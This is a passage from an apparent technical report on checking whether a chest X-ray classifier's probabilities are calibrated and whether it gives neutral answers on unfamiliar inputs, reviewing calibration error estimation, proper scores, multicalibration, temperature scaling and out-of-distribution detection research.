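Premise 1 is the easiest part of the maker's argument to test, because familiar cases keep arriving from the same three hospitals. The test must use only images that the developers did not use to train or adjust the model. Otherwise, the probabilities will seem to match the outcomes better than they do.

### What goes wrong without calibration

A doctor who treats everyone above a certain risk relies on the predicted risk itself, not only on how a model ranks patients. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a study of two million patients, the models discriminated about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%,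 it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011 would select 110. Despite its slightly higher AUROC, NICE Framingham would therefore lead doctors to treat nearly twice as many men, including some whose real risk was below the threshold.

Patients also use probabilities to decide on treatment. A couple may go through stressful in vitro fertilisation because a model overstated their chance of a birth, and better ranking of patients would not correct that overestimate.

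### Drawing the reliability diagram

The tester must first decide which probability to plot. Machine-learning researchers usually plot confidence against accuracy, while clinical researchers plot the probability of disease against the share of patients who have it. The two plots can disagree even when there are only two labels. Suppose the X-ray classifier gives 100 images a 90% probability of abnormality, and 80 of them are abnormal. It gives another 100 images a 10% probability, and none are abnormal. Its confidence in the label it chooses is 90% on all 200 images, and 180 of those labels are right, so the confidence plot shows a perfect match. The plot of abnormality probability shows that the model overstates the risk by ten percentage points in both groups.

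Equal-width bins divide the probability scale into equal intervals, and some may contain hardly any cases. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases, but they can mix very different probabilities. In a screening population where 3% of images are abnormal, nine of ten equal-mass bins might contain only very low predicted risks, while the tenth combines predictions as different as 5% and 95%.

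These choices can change the conclusion. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) used 32 versions of the calibration error to rank eight ways of recalibrating a network, and the rankings differed dramatically on the same predictions. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, let the data determine the bins by fitting a curve that never falls. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend a calibration plot with confidence intervals as the main tool. A single number doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk, and some models do both in different parts of the scale.

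### Chance errors in small test sets

Even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely have an ECE of zero. If its true accuracy in a bin is 80%, chance might make 17 or 14 of 20 answers right instead of 16. Because ECE uses absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. For a bin of $n_m$ answers with true accuracy $p$, the average chance gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi\, n_m}}.$$

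To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a perfectly calibrated model has ten equal-mass bins with confidence close to 80% in all of them.

| Test images | Average ECE from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 200 | 7 points |
| 2,000 | 2.3 points |
| 20,000 | 0.7 points |

The X-ray classifier's ECE was 3.1 points on 1,000 images in three bins. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would average about 1.5 points, so chance could account for about half of the measured error. But the overconfidence in the top bin is probably real, because the classifier made 35 mistakes there when its confidence implied 20, and chance would typically change that count by only four or five.

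Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a million test sets, each with 200 cases from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier. The usual method, with 15 equal-width bins, consistently reported large errors even though the true error was zero. With unlimited data, the method instead underestimates the error, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. The best number of bins therefore grows with the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived an optimal number from mathematical bounds on the bias.

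In the simulations, equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width ones. Roelofs and colleagues also recommend either subtracting an estimate of the chance error or using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence. For each of ten networks, they tried to choose the best of three recalibration methods, judged against curves fitted to the data. They chose correctly for three networks using the standard ECE and for seven using their method of choosing the bins. A newer estimator, *V-ECE* (2026), replaces the bins with a second classifier that predicts outcomes from the first model's probabilities. It works better than binning when there are many labels.

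### Proper scores and the Brier decomposition

A developer can also lower ECE by discarding information. Suppose the developer of the X-ray classifier keeps its labels but reports its overall accuracy, 82.1%, as the confidence on every image. On the 1,000 test images, ECE falls from 3.1 points to zero and accuracy stays the same, but the hospital can no longer tell which images need a radiologist. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that ECE and accuracy together cannot detect this, and recommends reporting a proper score as well.

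A score is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the model gives the true probabilities. Logarithmic loss is one such score. Another is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both the logarithmic loss and the Brier score. If a model assigns zero probability to the true label even once, its logarithmic loss becomes infinite, while the Brier penalty for that prediction is only 1.

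In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the cases by the probability they received, and let $o_k$ be the share of the $n_k$ cases in group $k$ in which the event happened, and $\bar o$ the overall share. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

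Reliability is the calibration error, so smaller is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the model separates cases with different event rates. Uncertainty depends on the population, not the model.

The table applies the formula to four models. In the first two rows, the event is a right answer, and the calculation treats confidences in the same bin as equal.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
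|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| Same labels, always 82.1% confident | 0 | 0 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| 2% risk for every patient, prevalence 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 20% risk for two equal groups with true risks of 10% and 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The Brier score correctly ranks the original classifier above the version with constant confidence. The model that gives every patient a 2% risk has the lowest score in the table, but only because the disease is rare. Like Dietterich's constant classifier, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot help a doctor decide whom to examine. Brier scores are therefore comparable only on the same data. The scaled Brier score partly corrects for prevalence by measuring the improvement over a model that always gives the overall rate. It is 13% for the X-ray classifier and zero for the other three.

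### Levels of calibration

Clinical researchers distinguish increasingly strict levels of calibration.

| Level | What must hold | Usual test | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | Ratio of observed to expected events | Enough to estimate one rate |
| Slope and intercept | The risks are also neither too extreme nor too close together on average | Two-parameter fit | Feasible with small data sets |
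| Full curve | Among patients given a 10% risk, 10% have the event, and so on along the scale | Calibration plot | At least 200 patients with the event and 200 without |
| Within subgroups | The curve holds in each group | A plot for each group | About that many in each group |
| Every combination of predictors | Each predicted risk is the true risk for such patients | None | Unattainable in practice |

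The two-parameter fit uses the log odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{event}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(\hat p)$$

The target for the slope $b$ is 1. To measure overall bias, the tester fixes $b$ at 1 and estimates the intercept $a$, whose target is 0. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its slope was 0.63, so its predicted risks were too extreme. With that slope alone, a predicted 90% would mean an actual risk of 80%, and a predicted 10% would mean 20%. Its intercept was −1.04, so its predicted risks were also too high overall. With that intercept alone, a predicted 50% would mean an actual risk of 26%.

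A model can rank cases well and do well on one level of calibration but fail on another. ADNEX, which predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91 and a calibration slope of 0.93 in a test on 894 women. But there were 23% more cancers than it predicted, and its calibration curve showed that its predicted risks were too low across nearly the whole scale.

When the test cases come from the same population as the training cases, a fitted model's average predicted risk will usually match the event rate, so a match is weak evidence of good calibration. The 2019 paper therefore advises testers to concentrate on the calibration slope in such tests, because it can reveal overfitting. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns, which makes its predicted risks too extreme on new patients.

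Checking the stricter levels of calibration quickly comes to require a lot of data. If 5% of X-rays are abnormal, the tester needs about 4,000 images to obtain 200 abnormal ones. Separate curves for each combination of two sexes, three age bands and three hospitals would take 18 times as many images, or 72,000, even if every group were the same size. The figure of 200 is only a suggested minimum for a full curve, since nobody has established how the requirement varies with prevalence.

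In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues also warn against treating good calibration and discrimination as proof that a model can support decisions. Neither accounts for how much harm a missed case or a false alarm does.

### Grouping loss and multicalibration

In the table above, the model that gives everyone a 20% risk passes the test of the full curve because 20% of all its patients have the disease, but its estimate is wrong for every patient. If treatment is worthwhile above a 15% risk, doctors who follow the model will unnecessarily treat the half of patients whose risk is 10%. If the threshold is 25%, they will fail to treat the half whose risk is 30%.

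Statisticians call this hidden error grouping loss. Let $Q$ be a patient's true risk and $C$ the average true risk of all patients who receive the same score. Under the Brier score, grouping loss is the average of $(Q - C)^2$. Here both groups are ten percentage points from the average, so the loss is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. A model that gave each group its correct risk would have a Brier score of 0.15 instead of 0.16. Although this difference is small, using the correct risks could change the treatment of half the patients.

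Testers usually can't observe $Q$, but they can look for groups of inputs that differ in accuracy at the same confidence. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) sorts a network's answers by confidence and uses half of the data to split each confidence level into regions, based on the network's internal representation of the inputs. It then compares accuracy between regions on the other half and corrects for chance differences. The result is a lower bound on how much accuracy varies at the same confidence, because the method can't detect variation within a region.

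They found substantial grouping loss in most of 15 image classifiers when the test pictures showed paintings, toys and other renditions of objects. One network was well calibrated overall after recalibration, but strongly overconfident on some kinds of picture and underconfident on others. On ordinary photographs like those in the training data, they found little or no grouping loss. This favors premise 1, because it suggests that calibration on familiar inputs need not conceal large errors. But the estimate is a lower bound, so a value near zero cannot rule out such errors, and results on photographs of everyday objects are weak evidence about subgroups of patients.

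Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, such as women, patients over 70 and patients from one hospital. Checking for multicalibration would expose the 20% model if the collection included its two groups, but not if membership in those groups depended on something nobody had recorded.

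Multicalibration can take more data than ordinary calibration. To build an ordinary calibrated predictor with error $\varepsilon$, developers need a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration requires roughly $1/\varepsilon^3$ when the number of groups grows as the error shrinks. Cutting the error from ten points to one would then take about 1,000 times as many cases, rather than 100 times as many. With a fixed number of groups, the requirement stays close to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, shows that for some collections of groups, measuring a given model's multicalibration error takes more computation than building a multicalibrated model. A hospital might therefore be unable to verify that a developer's model is multicalibrated,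 even when the developer could build one that is.

### What temperature scaling can and cannot change

If the reliability diagram shows overconfidence, developers usually correct it with temperature scaling, which divides every label's score by a constant $T$ before the softmax. They choose the $T$ that minimises logarithmic loss on held-out familiar cases. For example, if there are two labels and one scores 4 higher than the other, setting $T = 2$ lowers the model's confidence from 98.2% to 88.1%. Temperature scaling doesn't change which label scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

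With two labels, the ranking of the cases by confidence also stays the same. With three or more, a few cases can change places. Suppose one image has scores of 2, 1 and −10, and another has 2, 0.2 and 0.2. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the first image's confidence from 73% to 62% and the second's from 75% to 55%. The second falls further because it has two plausible alternatives to the top label, while the first has only one.

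Two patients with identical scores still have identical scores after temperature scaling, so no temperature can separate them if their true risks are 10% and 30%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that recalibration left grouping loss unchanged. With two labels, temperature scaling also keeps a predicted probability of 50% at 50%, whatever the true rate. Platt scaling, which fits both a slope and an intercept, can correct this kind of overall bias.

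A low ECE is weak evidence of how much a model has learned, because developers can often obtain one by adjusting a single number. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) recommends measuring the effect of that adjustment by the change in a proper score, since common calibration estimates can misstate the improvement when the test set is small.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

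All of these checks compare probabilities with a single correct label, which is often a majority vote among people who disagreed. If seven of ten readers call an image abnormal, the image is labeled "abnormal", and a model that gives that label 99% looks better than one that gives it 70%.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the effect on two data sets that preserve individual human answers. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments per sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full distributions of human answers, then tested both against the human answers on cases not used for fitting. The temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score in all nine combinations of model and data. The difference was only 0.002 to 0.003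 for photographs, but 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs.

The largest differences probably also arise because the cases used to fit the single-label temperature were unlike the test cases. In one half of ChaosNLI, that temperature left an ECE of 15 to 24 points, while the other left about 4 to 5. A temperature fitted to single labels on similar cases should not do so badly. Dogah fitted the other temperature on half of the test set itself, which gave it an advantage.

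In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by fitting every temperature on the same cases. They measured ECE against labels drawn at random from people's answers.

| Data and model | No scaling | Majority labels | All labels | One random label per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
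| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.9% | 18.7% | 9.8% | 10.1% |

Scaling with majority labels reduced the error in all three cases, but much of it remained. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found the same for ratings of cyberbullying, where scaling closed about half the gap to the human answers. Scaling can also make calibration against individual labels worse. In an artificial example from Tao and colleagues, where annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases, it reduced ECE against the majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised ECE against the individual labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

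One random label per case works because, over many cases, the labels preserve the 70 to 30 split that majority voting erases. A hospital could therefore calibrate a model against individual radiologists' readings without paying for a panel on every image. But the evidence from medicine is still limited, because the dermatologists in the skin-lesion test were simulated, and their rate of disagreement depended only on the diagnosis, not on how difficult each image was.

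The meaning of a calibrated probability also depends on the labels used to check it. Calibration against radiologists' opinions gives the chance that a randomly chosen radiologist would call an image abnormal, which may differ from the chance that the patient is ill. Radiologists could split evenly over a shadow that a later biopsy proves to be cancer, or agree on a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. The biopsy result is the better label for treatment decisions.

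## Checking whether unfamiliar inputs get the neutral answer

Premise 2 is that the model gives a neutral answer on unfamiliar inputs. Whether it appears to hold in testing depends heavily on which inputs the tester chooses. Knee X-rays or badly blurred images may well lower the model's confidence, which would make the premise look true. A harder test uses images that look ordinary but show a form of disease missing from the training data.

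### Training on some subtypes and testing on others

Su and colleagues ran this harder test on photographs. They trained networks to sort pictures into broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", but left some subtypes of every category out of the training data. In their largest data set, ImageNet-25, the networks trained on 383 subtypes from 25 categories and then classified pictures of 3,872 new subtypes from the same categories. For comparison, the networks also classified new pictures of the 383 familiar subtypes. A tester could do the same with the chest X-ray classifier by removing every case of one disease, such as tuberculosis, from the "abnormal" training images and then testing the classifier on those cases.

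Two smaller data sets, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, had only two training subtypes per category. A fourth, iNat-25, grouped several thousand species into 25 biological orders. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with familiar subtypes first and unseen ones second.

| Data set | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 |
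| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNat-25 | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 |

On ImageNet-25, accuracy fell by 30 points but confidence fell by only 11. A neutral answer would have a confidence of 4% if it gave all 25 labels equal probability, or about 31% if it followed the training base rates, because 117 of the 383 training subtypes were dogs. The network moved towards a constant answer, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but went less than a fifth of the way.

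The network still named the right category for 60.7% of the new pictures, so confidence of about 61% would have been more appropriate than a fully neutral answer. Its actual confidence was higher than 61% and far above the neutral level.

The same thing happened with all five architectures that Su and colleagues tried, from AlexNet (2012) to the more recent ConvNeXt. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

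#### Comparing new subtypes with damaged images

Su and colleagues tested whether confidence responds weakly to any loss of accuracy, and found that it fell more with corrupted images than with unseen subtypes when the loss of accuracy was the same. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, to pictures of familiar subtypes at five levels of severity. For each kind, they estimated the severity that would lower ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did, and compared the drops in confidence at that severity. Averaged over the four data sets, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. On ImageNet-25 alone, the figures were 18.6 and 10.8.

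The network therefore responds more to visible damage than to unfamiliar content. The comparison is weakest for iNat-25, where most corruptions reduced accuracy too much even at the lowest severity, leaving only three to average. But the difference had the same sign on all four data sets. A maker who demonstrates premise 2 with blurred X-rays has tested an easier case than a new disease, and even then confidence may fall too little. On ImageNet-25, confidence fell by 18.6 points while accuracy fell by 30.

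#### Evidence from medical images

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) ran an experiment similar to Su and colleagues' on images of skin lesions. They trained a classifier to label lesions "benign" or "malignant" but left two subtypes out of the training data, keratosis-like lesions (counted as benign) and actinic keratosis (counted as malignant). The error rate, averaged over every possible confidence threshold, was 0.5% on familiar images, 0.9% on corrupted ones, 0.8% on images from new clinics and 49.3% on the unseen subtypes.

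The average error rate is near 50%, so raising the threshold gives almost no protection. Eight other confidence scores did little better, and the best still had an average error rate of 45.5%. These subtypes probably made the test unusually hard, because some of the new benign lesions had the rough skin and irregular shapes of malignant lesions in the training data. In another test, on lung nodules in CT scans, unseen varieties raised the average error rate much less, from 6.7% to 12.1%.

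### How a mixed test set hides the failure

A maker might reply that its test set already includes some rare diseases, and that the overall calibration was good. The ImageNet-25 figures show why this is weak reassurance. ResNet-50's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 93.4 − 91.0 = 2.4 points on familiar subtypes and by 82.3 − 60.7 = 21.6 points on unseen ones. If unseen subtypes make up 5% of a test set, the overall gap is

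$$0.95 \times 2.4 + 0.05 \times 21.6 \approx 3.4 \text{ points}.$$

| Unseen subtypes in the test set | Overall gap | Share of all errors that fall on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 points | 0% |
| 1% | 2.6 points | 4% |
| 5% | 3.4 points | 19% |
| 20% | 6.2 points | 52% |

When unseen subtypes make up 5% of the test set, they account for almost a fifth of the errors but raise the overall gap between confidence and accuracy by only one point. In a test set of 10,000 images, 500 would show unseen subtypes. Judging by its confidence, the network should make about 89 mistakes on those 500, but it would make about 197.

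In a test set of 1,000 images, chance alone would typically move the overall gap by nearly a point, so the tester could easily miss the increase. Reporting the 50 unseen images separately would make the failure visible, because chance would move the gap on so few images by about seven points, and 21.6 is three times that. But the tester can only do this if the records name the disease in each image, rather than just labeling it "normal" or "abnormal".

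### What recalibration and detection recover

Temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence, reduced the error on unseen subtypes but left it well above the error on familiar ones. Su and colleagues fitted the temperature on familiar subtypes, as a maker would have to. On ImageNet-25, the ECE fell from 2.5 to 1.4 points on familiar subtypes and from 21.7 to 17.8 on unseen ones. On iNat-25, the ECE on unseen species fell further, from 19.3 to 8.3 points, but was still six times the recalibrated ECE on familiar species. Vector scaling, which adjusts each label's score separately, transferred even less well on three of the four data sets.

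The fitted temperature was too low for the unseen subtypes. When Su and colleagues fitted it to those subtypes, which would normally be unavailable for fitting, they obtained temperatures of about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 on familiar subtypes, and the ECE on unseen subtypes fell to between 2 and 5 points. The same temperatures raised the ECE on familiar subtypes to about 10 points because they made the network underconfident there. A maker would need one temperature for familiar images and another for unfamiliar ones, and would have to know which images are which.

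Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it seems, and the hospital's software flags any input whose score passes a threshold. Su and colleagues tried three common scores:

- The softmax score is the network's ordinary confidence, with low confidence counting as unfamiliar.
- The energy score combines the label scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Inputs on which all these scores are low count as unfamiliar.
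- The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features. If $h$ is the list of features for a new image, $\mu_c$ is their average for category $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together, the distance is $\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$.

The softmax score separated unseen subtypes from familiar ones on ImageNet-25 with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.71 for the energy score and 0.45 for the Mahalanobis distance, which is slightly worse than guessing. Su and colleagues attribute the last result to training the network only on category names, which doesn't require it to distinguish subtypes within a category. The network therefore represents pictures of a new subtype much like pictures of familiar ones.

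A softmax threshold set to flag 5% of familiar pictures caught 12% to 16% of pictures of unseen subtypes on three data sets and 6% on iNat-25. If 500 of a hospital's next 10,000 X-rays showed a disease missing from the training data, and the threshold performed as it did on those three data sets, it would flag 475 familiar images and only 60 to 80 of the new ones. Radiologists would review more than 500 images, and at least 420 cases of the new disease would go unflagged.

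Another approach is to adjust confidence according to how unusual each input is. In the 2023 paper *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues tested a network on a mixture of ordinary photographs and artistic renditions. Among answers with confidence between 66% and 94%, the network was overconfident by 4 percentage points on the most typical fifth of the pictures and by 35 on the least typical fifth. They improved calibration by correcting confidence more strongly on unusual inputs. But they estimated how unusual a picture was from the network's internal features, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. On unseen subtypes, where that distance performed no better than guessing, the method would probably fail to identify which pictures to correct.

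### Why detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the weak detection scores reflect a more basic problem than defects in those particular methods. A hospital wants to know whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data. Softmax confidence measures how clearly the model prefers one familiar label to the others, and feature distance measures whether the image produces unusual features inside the network. Neither necessarily indicates whether the image comes from a different distribution.

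Their example is a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The network learned only what distinguishes cats from dogs. If the airplane has some features the network associates with dogs, the network can classify it as a dog with high confidence.

The mismatch also causes false alarms. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so a network may reasonably be uncertain which label to assign to a familiar picture. Networks were about as uncertain about these pictures as about pictures of objects outside all their categories, and uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On average across 14 networks and several sets of unfamiliar pictures, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

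Feature distance fails if the network never learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54. In a separate test on ImageNet networks, they trained a classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets, so a simple distance measure has little chance of doing so.

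#### Remedies that leave the mismatch in place

Developers often recommend ensembles or Bayesian methods, which measure disagreement between several plausible models. That disagreement shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, because fewer different models remain plausible. But unfamiliar inputs do not become rarer as developers collect more familiar ones. Li and colleagues found that a Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as its training set grew.

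They also tried adding a label for "anything else". They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra label. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. The extra label helps if the developers can predict what kinds of unfamiliar input will arrive.

Estimating how common an input is among the training data does not settle the question either. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input $x$ comes from an unfamiliar source rises with the ratio

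$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}.$$

A density model estimates only the denominator, which is how common an input is in the familiar data. In an example from Li and colleagues, a measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 in familiar data and on 2 in unfamiliar data. A density model scores the values 2 and −2 the same because they are equally rare in the familiar data. But 2 is about 7 times as common in the unfamiliar data as in the familiar data, while −2 is about 400 times rarer in the unfamiliar data. Methods that use density to decide when to return a neutral answer have the same limit.

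However, detecting unfamiliar images is not always the right goal, because a classifier can label some of them correctly. Li and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on outliers reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10%. A model that satisfied premise 2 literally would give the neutral answer for images from every new hospital, including those it could classify correctly.

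#### Extreme values and ensembles

Unseen subtypes lie close to the training data. For inputs far from that data, Ulmer and Cinà proved in *Know Your Limits* (2021) that many uncertainty scores eventually stop changing with distance. Like Hein and colleagues, they move an input into one of a ReLU network's outermost regions, where the label scores are $f(x) = Vx + a$. But they increase only one measurement, such as a blood test result, and leave the others unchanged.

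1. If $V$ has no zero entries, the score for every label rises or falls without limit as the measurement grows.
2. Softmax flattens out at extreme scores, so the probabilities settle at fixed values.
3. In an ensemble, every member settles in this way, so their average and the disagreement between them settle too.

The theorem covers the highest softmax probability, the entropy, the variance between members and mutual information, a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose ten networks assess a patient's risk and a clerk types a potassium level of 41 instead of 4.1. If seven networks' predictions have levelled off at "high risk" and three at "low risk", the ensemble will give a 70% probability of high risk, and it would give the same probability for a level of 410. If all ten have levelled off at "low risk", the ensemble will give low risk a probability of almost 100%, with no disagreement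 between members, although no living patient could have such a level.

A threshold can still catch some of these inputs, because the fixed value can be a low confidence, as it is when the ensemble's members split evenly. The proof's assumption about $V$ fails where a boundary between labels runs parallel to the changing measurement. On artificial data, one kind of ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ avoided most of the problem. The theorem does not cover categories such as diagnosis codes, because they cannot grow without limit. A simple check that each value is physically possible would catch the potassium error more reliably than any of these scores.

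#### Detectors that work on one artifact and fail on another

Testing a detector on one kind of unfamiliar image may also mislead us about how it handles others. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on images of skin, chests and factory products. The skin classifier was trained only on images without the ink marks that dermatologists sometimes draw around a lesion. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Most of the 40 methods similarly did better when an artifact resembled the part of the image that the classifier relied on, which for the skin images was the reddish lesion.

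This is surprising, because black ink looks less like anything in the training images. Anthony and colleagues attribute it partly to the way feature-based methods discount differences along directions in which familiar images already vary a lot. Changes in ink color fell largely along those directions. The researchers also recolored the artifacts digitally to check that other differences between the images did not cause the effect. A tester who used only red ink would have overestimated the detector's performance on ink in general.

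A maker also cannot avoid the problem by choosing the detector that scored best in a published comparison. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) found that the best method depended on the network and on how much the new images differed from the familiar ones. When they differed greatly, scores based on the geometry of the features worked best in convolutional networks, while other methods were more consistent in vision transformers.

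### Newer models and training choices that help

Su and colleagues' averages hide large differences between categories. The network had trained on 117 subtypes of dog, and its accuracy was 98.7% on familiar dogs and 96.0% on new ones, with an ECE of about two points on both. It had trained on only three subtypes of big cat, and its accuracy fell from 96.0% on familiar big cats to 5.3% on new ones, while its ECE rose from 2 points to 81.

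Across the 25 categories, more training subtypes generally meant less overconfidence on new ones. To check whether variety itself was responsible, Su and colleagues kept the number of training pictures per category fixed and increased the number of subtypes from one to four. The difference in ECE between unseen and familiar subtypes fell from 31 points to 23. The number of subtypes does not predict how well a model will do on a particular category, though. Vegetables and fish each had 11 training subtypes, but accuracy on new ones was 50% for vegetables and 81% for fish. A maker can reasonably expect a benefit from collecting more varieties of lung disease, but it still has to test the model on unfamiliar ones.

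Pretraining also helped. When Su and colleagues started from a network already trained to identify ImageNet's individual classes, the difference in ECE on ImageNet-25 fell from 19.2 points to 12.8. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.45 to 0.75, presumably because the network had learned to distinguish subtypes. Su and colleagues leave open whether large vision-language models behave differently and whether the problem extends to text or tabular data.

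#### Underconfidence as a safety margin

Evidence from 2025 is more favorable to newer models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones. On familiar ImageNet pictures, the recent networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its ECE was 9.4 points, compared with 3.8 for an older vision transformer. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the recent networks' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

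Hekler and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the falling ECE than that the recent networks recognize unfamiliar pictures. Shift makes networks more confident relative to their accuracy, which in these networks cancels some of the initial underconfidence. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with 77% confidence, and on new pictures its accuracy falls by ten points and its confidence by five. The gap shrinks from nine points to four, even though confidence has fallen only half as far as it should. If the maker had first raised confidence to 86% to satisfy premise 1, the same change would have left the network overconfident by five points.

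Something like this happened to EVA. After temperature scaling on familiar pictures, its ECE on the two most severe levels of corruption was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher than without recalibration. Even after recalibration, however, the recent networks had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift, so underconfidence does not explain the whole improvement.

The advantage did not carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to skin lesions and corrupted the images, ECE rose along with the error rate in every network, including the recent ones. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, not from the design of the networks. Su and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained a smaller ConvNeXt from scratch, and on ImageNet-25 its ECE rose by 21.3 points on unseen subtypes, slightly more than ResNet-50's.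 The same test would not have been fair for the pretrained networks, because their pretraining data included the collection from which Su and colleagues drew the new subtypes.

#### Choices during training and calibration

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports on 420 models trained to find out which choices improve calibration under realistic shifts. The eight tasks included mammograms from new scanners and a chest X-ray task very close to this report's example. In the X-ray task, models trained to separate "no finding" from "diseased" were tested on images from another source. Two other tasks used subtypes of everyday objects and animals that were absent from training.

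Fine-tuning a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, gave better calibration under shift than training from scratch, regardless of the other methods used. Averaging three models also helped, and averaging fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. Recalibrating each model before averaging worked better than recalibrating the average. Some of the gain on unseen subtypes may come from pretraining data that already contained them, as with the ImageNet networks. A hospital would not get that benefit for a disease that is new to everyone.

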